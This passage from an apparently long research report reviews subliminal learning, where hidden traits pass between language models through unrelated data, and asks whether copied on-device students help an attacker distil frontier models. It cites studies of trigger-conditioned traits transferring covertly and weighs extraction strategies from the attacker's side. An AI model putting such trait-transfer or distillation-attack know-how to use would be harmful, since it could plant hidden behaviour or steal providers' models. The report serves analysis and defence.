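where $\eta$ is the step size. The inner product of $\delta$ and $\Delta$ shows whether the two models are moving the same way:

$$\Delta^{\top}\delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0.$$

A squared length is never negative, so the student's first step can't point away from the teacher's change. It points partly along that change whenever the outputs reflect any of it. If the teacher's change was one small training step on some task, the student's step also reduces the error on that task, even though the student has seen no examples of it.

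An invented model with two weights and one output shows why the shared start matters. Training changes the teacher's weights by $\Delta = (3, -1)$, and the output responds to them at rates $J = (1, 2)$, so it rises by $1 \times 3 + 2 \times (-1) = 1$. A student with the same starting weights raises its own output by moving along $(1, 2)$. The inner product of that direction with $\Delta$ is 1, so the student moves partly in the direction the teacher moved. In an unrelated student, the output might respond to the same weights at rates $(-1, 2)$. To raise its output by the same amount, this student moves along $(-1, 2)$, whose inner product with $\Delta$ is −5, so it moves away from the teacher while learning to imitate it. With other numbers it might have moved closer, but this isn't guaranteed. For the same reason, a provider can't be sure that antidistillation sampling, which relies on one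 small model's gradients, will harm a very different model.

The theorem covers a single small step. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the effect survives the many steps of ordinary training in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They gave the network three extra outputs with no meaning and trained the teacher on digits. A student with the same random starting weights then learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs, seeing only images of noise. It then classified 55% of real digits correctly, averaged over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing. On 78% of steps, the student's update pointed very slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition. When the researchers removed that part of each update, the student matched the extra outputs just as well but recognised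 only 10% of digits.

The effect needs favourable conditions even in toy networks. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive the same guarantee for networks like this one and report that transfer required a shared starting point. They also show that the number of outputs the student matches limits how much can transfer. Zhang and Chen tested a more restricted channel. They started a teacher and a student from the same trained weights, taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained the student to match only the teacher's answers about digits. A narrow conventional network picked up about 41% of its teacher's confusion. Wider ones picked up less, and the kind of network usually used for images picked up almost none. Transfer also weakened when training had moved the teacher far from the shared start.

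### Language models with different relatives

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect in language models largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4.1, whose preference for owls did not pass to a Qwen model through numbers.

Later work has found some transfer between unrelated models, but much less than between related ones. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) comes close to the experiment that would answer this report's question, though it tested a preference rather than a skill. A Qwen model instructed to love cats wrote a million number sequences, and the researchers trained a Qwen student and a Llama student of similar size on them. The Qwen student then named cats in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student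 did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training. Each setting was run only once, but chance variation between runs would not easily explain so large a gap.

Tang and colleagues tested different kinds of shared lineage separately, using two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo, whose developers trained many near-identical versions. Some versions started from the same random weights but were trained on different text, or on the same text in a different order. Others were trained on the same text but started from different weights. Each teacher had a preference for one animal and generated number sequences to train the student. The researchers measured transfer as the rise in the student's probability of naming that animal, compared with a control student whose teacher had no such preference.

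| What teacher and student had in common | Runs above every control | Median transfer in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| **Pythia** | | |
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Same data order, different initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo** | | |
| Same pretrained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same initial weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
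| Same text, different initial weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| **Other pairs** | | |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The medians make the distant pairs look better than they were, because they leave out every run that failed to beat the highest control. When teacher and student differed in size, 82% of runs failed to do so. The successes were still too common to be chance, and Tang and colleagues conclude that transfer requires none of these shared properties. Two months earlier, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) had argued in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that teacher and student must share a starting point.

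The two papers agree more on what makes transfer strong. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights, then used the noisy version as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They suggest that much of the signal travels through accidental connections, such as a link between owls and certain numbers, that only a copy of the same model would have. This would explain why the table's numbers fall so steeply once the teacher and student are no longer the same model. A small model is most likely to be related to its developer's larger ones through shared training text, which added about one point in OLMo.

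The advantage of a closely related teacher also depends on how the student trains. When Tang and colleagues switched to on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote, same-model pairs no longer had a consistent advantage. The preference transferred to the student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and in 13 of the 30 it transferred more strongly than it did from a teacher made from the student's own base model.

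Some models also learn better than others, whatever the teacher. Tang and colleagues paired teachers and students taken from 13 points in the pretraining of a single Pythia model, and repeated this for other versions. The product of one number for the teacher and one for the student, corrected for how close together the two points were, accounted for 95–98% of the variation. Each pair came from a single training run, so the pattern may not hold for unrelated models. But it fits the BERT results, in which choosing a good learner mattered more than choosing a related one.

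### A shipped student is a different kind of relative

The strong results all involve a student that starts as a copy of the model its teacher came from. A shipped student can't be a copy of a frontier teacher, because it has four billion weights to the teacher's several hundred billion, and the tables that hold those weights have different shapes. The proof above compares the student's change with the teacher's change weight by weight, so it doesn't apply to such a pair.

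A developer could narrow the gap by building the student from parts of the teacher, such as by keeping only some of its layers. Kitkana and Arora note that starting a student from weights derived from its teacher often improves distillation. Such a student would inherit part of the teacher's initialization, but nobody seems to have measured how much subliminal transfer that preserves. For a student not built from its teacher, the closest rows in Tang and colleagues' table are those for different sizes and different initial weights, where transfer was small.

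In their on-policy experiments, a Pythia model with 160 million weights, the smallest they tested, passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights but acquired little from any of them. This is also discouraging for an attacker with a shipped student, who needs transfer from a large model to a small one. But the evidence is weak because it comes from one small model, and Tang and colleagues did see a 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model pass a preference to smaller ones.

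A shipped student is special because it has already learned from the teacher's answers or probabilities, and none of these experiments tests the effect of that. Earlier distillation brings the student's behaviour closer to the teacher's without making their weights correspond. It is still unknown whether it also helps the student learn faster from the same teacher later.

### A preference is not a skill

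We could infer little about mathematics or programming from even a strong result about favourite animals, because a preference can be a very simple change to a model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, another 2026 study, attributes the effect to the student learning a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that shifts the model's internal state in one direction. It also found that the effect vanished in three open models when training adjusted all the weights instead of a small add-on.

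Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the same and showed that a small change to the prompt can nearly remove the effect. LoRA is the usual form of add-on, and its rank sets how many numbers it trains. With a rank of 32, a Qwen student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the test began with the same standard introduction as its training. Without that introduction, it named them in 13%, close to the 9% before training. Tang and colleagues got transfer in a small Pythia model by training all its weights, so the add-on isn't essential. But a head start that depends on the opening sentence of the prompt would be little help to someone building a general model.

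In the Pythia experiments, longer training often strengthened the transferred preference but made the student worse at ordinary text prediction. The control students also got worse at text prediction, without gaining the preference.

Dubiński and colleagues tested skills directly, and their results are the best evidence that lineage can help a student learn more than preferences. They trained a Qwen model with 35 billion weights to count letters in strings of words, raising its accuracy from 27% to 98%. They then had it answer 11,000 everyday requests, removed anything related to spelling or counting, and trained two students on the answers. Control students learned from the same model before its counting training.

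| Student | Before training | Control | Taught by the letter counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same Qwen model | 27.3% | 26.6% | 44.1% |
| Nemotron, an unrelated model of similar size | 9.8% | 9.3% | 9.5% |

The related student improved by 17 points, and by 32 when the researchers restricted training to one type of layer in both models. The unrelated student, Nemotron, gained nothing, although it was capable of learning the task, since training it directly on counting examples raised its score to 80.9%.

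That last number matters most for an attacker, because someone who wants a teacher's programming ability buys programs from it, not lists of numbers or advice on etiquette. An unrelated model can learn the skill from answers that display it. A related model may also learn from hidden signals, but no one has measured how much they add when the answers already show the skill.

The hidden channel was also much weaker for a skill that the student lacked. Dubiński and colleagues taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, an arbitrary rule that no pretraining text could contain. A student with the same starting weights learned part of the rule from unrelated text when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the correct answers, compared with 92% for the teacher's. When the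 student trained on the teacher's text alone, it learned to answer with four whole numbers but learned nothing about which numbers were correct. If a frontier API returned only text, an attacker could train a student only on the teacher's text, even with a perfect copy of the teacher's starting weights.

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the instruction that best explained a set of numbers written by a teacher model. They recovered descriptions of the teacher's favourite animal even from data that had no effect on a student in normal training. Changing how the student trained, for example by adjusting only the vectors that represent each token, then produced an effect in some models that had shown none. So a failure to transfer doesn't always mean that the signal is missing from the text, which is one reason to expect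 better methods. Hu et al.'s method still relied on the model that had written the data, not a smaller related model.

### When a shared tokenizer helps

The tokenizer is the only thing a shipped student can inherit unchanged from its teacher. Sharing it doesn't help an attacker who has only the teacher's text. XLNet splits words into tokens differently from BERT, but it still learned more from BERT's answers than a BERT student did.

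The difference appears when the teacher's probabilities are available. Suppose the teacher's tokenizer splits "tokenizer" into "token" and "izer", while the student's splits it into "tok" and "enizer". Training the student requires a probability for "enizer" after "tok", but the teacher has none for that piece, so the two models can't be matched token by token here.

One way to handle different tokenizers is to compare the probabilities of whole stretches of text that begin and end at the same place in both. If the teacher gives "token" a probability of 0.6 and then "izer" 0.9, it gives the whole word about 0.54. A student with 0.5 for "tok" and then 0.4 for "enizer" gives it 0.20, and training can raise that towards 0.54. This method loses the teacher's probabilities for alternatives, such as the probability that the word would end after "token", which account for much of the value of soft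 labels.

Tang and colleagues used a simpler method for pairs from different families, scoring only the tokens on which both tokenizers agreed. Preferences still passed between Pythia and an OLMo model, and between two generations of Qwen. These tokenizers were already similar, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on a pair such as Llama and Gemini.

A student may not need the whole vocabulary. When Tang and colleagues kept only the teacher's top tokens at each position, transfer was strongest with 5 to 30 tokens and weaker with all 50,304. Which tokens they kept also mattered, since removing 43 tokens for animal names from the top-10 calculation eliminated most of the transfer. If two vocabularies only partly match, an attacker could therefore lose very little of the signal or most of it, depending on which tokens they don't share.

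An attacker's disadvantage without the teacher's probabilities varies just as widely. Krishna and colleagues found that giving the attacker the teacher's chosen label without its probabilities reduced accuracy by less than one point on each of three tasks. Those tasks had two or three possible labels, and the labels taught the skill directly. Dubiński and colleagues found a much bigger difference for a hidden trait. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt mentioned a woman's name, then had it write number sequences. Students trained on 90,000 sequences with the teacher's probabilities answered in French 23.5% of the time. With text alone, a student saw about 3.4 million examples before it showed any sign of the habit, and it peaked at 17%. These last two experiments used different teachers and training settings, so the ratio between their example counts is only a rough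 guide.

Both results suggest that a shared tokenizer most helps the developer, who has all the probabilities. The larger of Apple's two on-device models may be an example. Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, studied it without opening its files and reports that its tokenizer has the same 262,144-entry vocabulary as Google's Gemma 3. He calls the tokenizer the one part of Google's contribution that an outsider can measure. MacRumors reports in *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) that an Apple executive said the company had refined its models using outputs from Gemini.

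"Outputs" could mean text or probabilities. Sharing the teacher's vocabulary would make it easy to train on probabilities, so Simon's finding is weak evidence that Apple did. But Apple may instead have adopted a good tokenizer that Google gives away. The second possibility matters more to an attacker, because Gemma 3 is an open-weight model and anyone can download its vocabulary, along with weights to train, without copying it from a Mac.

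## Are shipped students better than open models of the same size?

Whether the weights on a device are better than weights anyone can download depends on the product. Google installs Gemini Nano on phones and also publishes Gemma, and the two have become nearly the same model. Apple does not publish the weights of its on-device models, so outsiders have to judge them by how well they perform.

### From Gemini Nano to Gemma 4

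Gemini Nano was a shipped student with no open equivalent at first. Google's first technical report on Gemini, in December 2023, described two versions of Nano, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion weights. Google distilled both from larger Gemini models and stored them at 4 bits per weight. Two months later, it released the first Gemma models as a separate line.

In May 2025, Google announced Gemma 3n, an open model for phones. Gonzalez and Shivanna (2025), in *Announcing Gemma 3n preview*, wrote that the same architecture would power the next generation of Gemini Nano. They presumably meant nano-v3, which Google launched on the Pixel 10 that August, according to Chang, Huang and Yan (2025), in *The latest Gemini Nano with on-device ML Kit GenAI APIs*. But two models can share an architecture, which is only the layout of the network, and have entirely different weights, so this link alone didn't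 make Gemma 3n a substitute for a copied Nano.

In April 2026 Google described a much closer link. McCullough (2026), in *Gemma 4*, called the new open model "the base model" for Gemini Nano 4. A base model normally supplies the weights as well as the layout. According to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026), Nano 4 Fast comes from Gemma 4 E2B and Nano 4 Full from Gemma 4 E4B. According to Li's *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones*, the first phones with Nano 4 were the Pixel 11 series and three Samsung foldables, which came out in the summer.

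The E in these names stands for "effective". Gemma 4 E2B has 5.1 billion weights, but 2.8 billion of them are in tables used only for lookups, so the model runs about as fast as one with 2.3 billion. E4B has 8 billion weights, of which 4.5 billion are effective.

*On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* (Chen and Iyengar, 2025) called Chrome the widest deployment of Gemini Nano. Chrome is a less certain case, though, because Google doesn't appear to say which generation the browser now downloads. If it is still the 2025 generation, the most closely related open model may share only its architecture. An attacker could still download Gemma 4, which is newer.

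### What Google adds to the open model

Google describes the difference between Gemma 4 and Nano 4 only briefly. Its *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* says that code written for Gemma 4 will also work on Nano 4, and that phones with Nano 4 will benefit from "additional performance optimizations". That sounds like speed and battery life, neither of which would help someone training the model on a server. Tuning for the phone's processor isn't exclusive to Nano either. *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (Bonggolto, 2026) reported that Google released a version of the open E2B for the Pixel's own chip in July.

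McCullough wrote that Google had optimised Nano 4 for quality as well as performance, so Google may have trained it further after starting from Gemma 4, perhaps on more of Gemini's answers or probabilities. Google doesn't appear to have said whether it did. Any such training would be the only part of Nano 4 that might give an attacker an advantage over using Gemma 4.

Some of the tuning for individual features isn't in the base model. Chang and colleagues explain that Google tests each feature, such as summarising or proofreading, and trains a small LoRA add-on for it where necessary. Chen and Iyengar describe the same arrangement in Chrome. An attacker could copy the base model without the add-ons. That copy would be less shaped by spelling correction than one might expect, but it would also be even more similar to Gemma.

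The open model may have learned from soft labels too. Google's March 2025 report on Gemma 3 describes pretraining by distillation, in which the student matched the teacher's probabilities for 256 sampled tokens at each position. According to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google pretrained Gemma 4 in a similar way and gave it the same tokenizer as Gemini. Google doesn't name the teacher, although a Gemini model is the obvious candidate.

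Even if soft labels leave valuable knowledge of Gemini in a small model's weights, as supporters of the head-start view believe, an attacker may have no reason to copy Nano. Gemma 4 probably contains much of that knowledge already, at 16 bits per weight and under a licence that allows anyone to train it further.

Google DeepMind publishes standard test scores for Gemma 4, but Google appears to have published none for Nano 4. The closest thing to an outside test is an informal one in Android Authority's *I tested Google’s upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026), where a reviewer gave the same few prompts to the previous Nano and to previews of both new versions. Both new models correctly solved 3x + 27 = 48, answering 7, while the old one answered 8. All three miscounted the r's in "strawberry". This suggests that Nano 4 is better than its predecessor, but the reviewer didn't compare it with Gemma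 4.

Google DeepMind's reported scores for the Gemma family are the best available guide to what an attacker can get for free. The scores are percentages and cover broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro), competition mathematics (AIME 2026), programming (LiveCodeBench), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and software tool use (Tau2).

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
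| Gemma 4 E2B | 60.0 | 37.5 | 44.0 | 43.4 | 24.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 69.4 | 42.5 | 52.0 | 58.6 | 42.2 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.2 | 77.5 | 72.0 | 78.8 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 82.6 | 88.3 | 77.1 | 82.3 | 68.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.2 | 89.2 | 80.0 | 84.3 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 67.6 | 20.8 | 29.1 | 42.4 | 16.2 |

A copy of Nano 4 would give an attacker roughly what the models in the first two rows offer, but every model in the table is free to download. The 12-billion-weight model scores 35 points higher than E4B in mathematics and 27 points higher in tool use. Any extra tuning in Nano 4 would have to produce remarkably large gains to make up that difference.

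The table also weakens the concern that s1's success with a 32-billion-weight base might not carry over to much smaller open models. Gemma 4 E4B scores 58.6 on GPQA Diamond, about the same as s1 after its training (56.6, or 59.6 with the "Wait" trick). The testing conditions may differ, and E4B has already had the kind of reasoning training that s1's base lacked, so an attacker who repeated that training might not get another large gain. But small open models are clearly much stronger than in early 2025.

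Google builds Gemini Nano from Gemma, an open model, so an open model of about equal quality exists. The risk of being caught also differs less between using Nano and using Gemma than it would between another shipped student and an open model. The weights of a model that began as a copy of Nano 4 would closely resemble Gemma 4's, and Google would have to show that they resembled Nano 4's even more.

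Similarly, Microsoft said in December 2024 that Phi Silica, the on-device model it installs on Copilot+ PCs, was derived from Phi-3.5-mini, an open-weight model with 3.8 billion parameters. Based on that description, an attacker who copied Phi Silica would have gained only Microsoft's later tuning, because Phi-3.5-mini was already free.

### Apple's models and their Google teacher

Apple's products are the harder test because Apple offers no open version of them. Apple announced two on-device models in June 2026. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion weights and is dense, meaning it uses all of them for every token. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion weights but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, depending on the request.

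Most sparse models choose a new set of weights for each token, which works only if the whole model is in fast memory. Apple keeps Core Advanced in flash storage, alongside photos and apps. A small part of the model reads the request and loads the groups of weights it needs into memory, then occasionally revises the choice as the model writes. According to Simon, who studied the model on a MacBook Pro, all 20 billion weights fit in a 4.95-gigabyte file, or about 2 bits per weight. Both the compression and the sparse design could make a copy harder to train further.

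Apple describes the models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Amar Subramanya, its vice-president for AI, called them "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini", as quoted in *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*. Craig Federighi, who runs Apple's software, said that Apple relied on none of the Gemini models Google deploys, according to MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026).

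The two statements can both be true if Gemini helped to train Apple's models but doesn't run inside them. They leave open whether the teacher was a Gemini model that Google also sells through its API or one it prepared for Apple and never released. An attacker can query only the models Google sells, so if the teacher was a different one, the student would be less similar to any model the attacker could distil.

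An iPhone or Mac may therefore carry a student model whose teacher Apple doesn't own. Google controls what its API returns and what it publishes as Gemma, but Apple decides how to protect the files on its devices. If someone copied Core Advanced and used it to distil Gemini, Google would suffer much of the commercial harm, even though a test of the resulting weights would point to Apple as their source.

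Here too, an attacker could use Gemma instead of the extracted copy of Apple's student. Gemma is free, uses Gemini's tokenizer, and comes from Google, which also made Apple's teacher. Apple's student would be a better starting model for distilling Gemini only if it had learned more from Gemini than Gemma did, or if it were a stronger model overall.

### Apple's models against open ones

In mid-2025, Apple's shipped on-device model was roughly level with the best open models of its size, even on tests that Apple chose. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models Tech Report 2025* describes a model of about 3 billion weights, trained to work at 2 bits per weight. In Apple's own tests, it narrowly beat Qwen-2.5-3B and came close to Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, according to The Decoder's *Apple's new AI benchmarks show its models still lag behind leaders*. *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile* describes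 the results of human evaluations against models of similar or greater size as mixed. These are Apple's latest comparisons with open models, and they predate the new models.

Apple has published comparisons of its 2026 models only with its own earlier systems. Its graders preferred AFM 3 Core's answer on 45.6% of prompts and the 2025 model's on 23.3%, with no preference on the rest. Apple promised standard test scores in a technical report "later this summer". The report doesn't seem to have appeared. By late October, Simon was assembling his own description of the larger model because Apple hadn't published one.

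Without those scores, one can only roughly estimate AFM 3 Core's ability. Its predecessor was about as good as Gemma-3-4B. According to the Gemma Team, the new Gemma 4 E2B roughly matches Gemma 3 27B, which is almost seven times the size of Gemma-3-4B. That comparison favours Gemma 4 E2B, because it reasoned at length before answering and Gemma 3 didn't. Even so, AFM 3 Core would have needed a very large improvement in one year to keep up with open models, and a two-to-one preference among graders doesn't show whether it improved that much. A free model of equal or better general ability probably exists, but nobody has published the test that would confirm it.

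Simon compared Core Advanced with open models on the same MacBook in October 2026, and it came last of four in mathematics. The ranking may come from the set he used to measure energy, which had only 20 problems. If so, each problem is worth five percentage points and a narrow defeat would mean little. But Apple's advice also suggests weakness in mathematics. Simon reports that the company's developer guide lists basic mathematics, code and logical reasoning as "capabilities to avoid" with the on-device model.

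Core Advanced was more efficient, using about a third of the energy of the best open version Simon ran. Shortly after a long request, it and its accompanying safety models held 2 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 15 for an open model of the same class. These savings matter on a laptop that has to run other programs, but they would help an attacker little, because the attacker would train on rented servers and could move the finished model to a different design.

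The open model closest to Core Advanced in total and active weights is Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has about 25 billion weights, with 3.8 billion active at a time. It scores 88.3% on AIME 2026. Apple has published no AIME score for Core Advanced, but it doesn't recommend the model for basic mathematics, so the model is unlikely to score close to Gemma.

A low score before distillation doesn't prove that a model is a poor starting point, as fine-tuning experiments by Lin and colleagues showed. Core Advanced may have mathematical ability that a small set of worked solutions would bring out, as 1,000 examples did for s1. Simon notes that the public interface loads the base model together with an adapter, so his tests measured the two combined. These points make me less sure that Core Advanced is worse, but they aren't evidence that it is better.

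### Good at dictation, poor at code

Apple built Core Advanced for other tasks, such as speech and dictation. Listeners rated its synthetic voice 4.15 out of 5, against 3.87 for Apple's existing system. In dictation comparisons, people preferred Core Advanced 44.7% of the time and the old system 17.6%. The developer guide recommends the on-device model for tasks such as summarising, classifying text, extracting names and writing game dialogue.

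An attacker who wanted a dictation tool might find such a model attractive, but would gain little by training it on programs written by a frontier model. Apple does not compare its model with open models on the agentic and coding skills that the accused companies wanted, and it tells developers to use something else for code.

Preference ratings are also a doubtful measure of general skill. Apple's graders rated answers on following instructions, truthfulness and presentation. Presentation alone can earn high ratings, as it did for the models Gudibande and colleagues tested, which were trained to imitate ChatGPT. AFM 3 Core may well have improved in ability too, since Apple says it greatly expanded pretraining, but the ratings don't distinguish better ability from better presentation.

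Open models better than Core Advanced already exist for mathematics and probably for code. Whether any are better for speech is unclear, because Apple compared its voices and dictation only with other Apple systems.

### What would change the answer

Google has so far released the open model before the closed one. Gemma 3n came out about three months before nano-v3, and Gemma 4 about four months before the first Nano 4 phones. If Google stopped publishing small models, or kept its best one for phones, Nano would again have no free equivalent, as in 2023. Attackers could still use Qwen and other open models of the same size, but those have no known link to Gemini.

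A large performance gap between Nano 4 and Gemma 4 would also matter, because it would suggest that Google had taught Nano something it left out of the open model. Anyone with a Pixel 11 could look for such a gap, without access to Nano's weights, by giving both models the same few hundred problems in mathematics and programming. The same test would work for Apple's models, and Apple could answer much of the question itself by publishing their scores on standard benchmarks beside those of Gemma 4 and current Qwen models.

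The answer would change most if Anthropic or OpenAI installed a closed small model on users' devices. Most of the public complaints about distillation concern Claude and GPT, but neither company appears to ship such a model, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b is free to download. Gemini Nano has no more known shared lineage with Claude than Gemma does, so an attacker distilling Claude would prefer Nano only if it were the better model overall. If Anthropic shipped a small Claude, an attacker could not download a close equivalent from Anthropic. The nearest substitutes would be models such as TeichAI's 4.5-billion-weight Qwen, which hobbyists have trained on Claude's answers.

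## How much more can a small, compressed model learn from a frontier teacher?

An attacker might still start from a shipped student, for instance if its developer publishes no open equivalent. How much the student could then learn from the teacher's answers depends on its size, its pretraining and how the developer compressed it to fit on a device. Size and pretraining limit open models too, while compression is mostly a problem for the copied student.

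### Why a stronger teacher can produce a worse student

The most detailed study of these limits is *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), by a group mostly at Apple. The group trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens, then fitted a formula for how well a trained student predicts ordinary web text. Each student started from random weights and learned only from its teacher's probabilities, so soft-label distillation replaced ordinary pretraining.

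They score each model by its average loss per token of real text, so lower is better. Their formula for the student's loss $L_S$ is

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde L_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

Here $L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $N_S$ is the number of weights in the student and $D_S$ is the number of tokens the student learns from. $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the same student would reach through ordinary pretraining on that many tokens. The other letters are positive constants fitted to the training runs. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%.

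The last bracket represents the student's own limits and shrinks as the student gets more weights or more tokens. The middle bracket is close to 1 when the teacher is much better than the student, and falls as the teacher gets worse. A better teacher has two opposite effects. It lowers $L_T$, the student's target, but raises $1/L_T^{c_0}$, which multiplies the student's shortfall.

The figures below show the two effects with invented numbers. In them, $c_0$ is 2, the middle bracket is 1, and the last bracket (including its exponent) is 4 for a small student and 1 for a larger one.

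| Teacher's loss | Small student's loss | Larger student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.44 | 3.11 |
| 2.5 | 3.14 | 2.66 |
| 2.0 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 1.6 | 3.16 | 1.99 |

The small student does best with a teacher whose loss is 2.0 and gets worse with a better one, while the larger student still improves with a better teacher. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that students' predictions diverged further from their teachers' as the teachers improved, which suggests better teachers were harder to imitate.

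An earlier study, *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), proposed that a student's size determines the best size of teacher. In Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, the teacher's size affected the student only through the teacher's loss, and the student's amount of training mattered as well as its size. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) also found that giving a teacher more weights or more training could make its student worse, and that a weak teacher could improve a stronger student.

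Training a student of fixed size on more tokens shrinks the term $B/D_S^{\beta}$ but does not change $A/N_S^{\alpha}$. The second term corresponds to $e_\infty$, the error that remained after unlimited examples in the invented head-start curves. It should be roughly the same for an open model with the same number of weights.

Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation can't reach a lower loss than ordinary pretraining once both have enough data or compute, though it gets there sooner if a teacher already exists. This counts against the strongest version of the head-start view, which was that a developer's soft labels might lower $e_\infty$ itself and so give the shipped student a permanent lead. However, the result concerns predicting web text, and a student might still keep some lasting advantage in imitating its own teacher.

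Song and Zheng point out that the law describes distillation during pretraining. An attacker would instead fine-tune a finished model on written answers, so the law's constants would differ even if the capacity gap remained.

### Small students and long reasoning

Fine-tuning experiments have found a similar gap. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten Qwen and Llama models on solutions to 7,500 competition mathematics problems. One comparison was between long reasoning traces, with frequent backtracking, and short ones, from two Qwen-family teachers with 32 billion weights each. The other was between solutions from a Qwen teacher with 72 billion weights and solutions from one with 3 billion. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

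| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
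| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Every student with 3 billion weights or fewer learned more from short traces, and every larger one learned more from long traces. The teacher's size mattered less, since only the three smallest students did better with the small teacher. The size at which long traces become more effective is between 3 and 7 billion weights, close to the size of the models that now ship on phones.

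This may make withholding raw reasoning traces a weaker defence, because the answers that providers still sell often include a short worked solution. An attacker with a 3-billion-weight student might lose nothing by training on those solutions instead of long traces. Withholding long traces would still hurt an attacker with a model like the 32-billion-weight Qwen, which gained almost 14 points more from long traces than from short ones.

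The gap isn't fixed. When Li and colleagues mixed one part long traces with four parts short, the 3-billion-weight Qwen student scored 45.9, better than with either kind alone, and the Llama student of the same size rose to 35.1. A 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model specialised for mathematics had a much smaller gap than the general model of the same size. Li and colleagues suggest that small models struggle partly because they know too little about the subject, which more pretraining could fix without adding weights.

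Papers from 2026 mostly accept the gap but disagree about how much it matters. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) attributes part of it to the teachers, because developers train reasoning models to solve problems, not to write solutions a small model can learn from. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites a finding that small students get sharply worse when their training data includes even a little long reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the success of Li and colleagues' mixture. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) asks whether the usual tests are close enough to real use to show that the gap matters in practice.

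The training method can also determine whether a larger teacher helps or hurts a small student. In *SOD* (2026), a 0.6-billion-weight student trained by ordinary on-policy distillation did worse with a 14-billion-weight teacher than with a 4-billion-weight one. A version that counted some steps more than others reversed this. Results are mixed for models that also process images. *Switch-KD* (2026) found that a larger teacher changed a 0.5-billion-weight student's score from 60.1 to 59.8, a difference small enough to be noise, and raised a 1.5-billion-weight student's score from 64.8 to 65.3. *CompoDistill* (2025) found that larger teachers produced better students at both student sizes it tested, including 0.5 billion. All three methods use the teacher's probabilities or internal states, which an outsider with only the teacher's text doesn't have.

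### What a better starting model is worth

DeepSeek has published the largest comparison of different starting models trained on the same teacher's text. The table gives the scores that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports for the six open models trained on R1's roughly 800,000 examples. Each score is the percentage of problems the model solved at the first attempt in mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), science (GPQA Diamond) or programming (LiveCodeBench).

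| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
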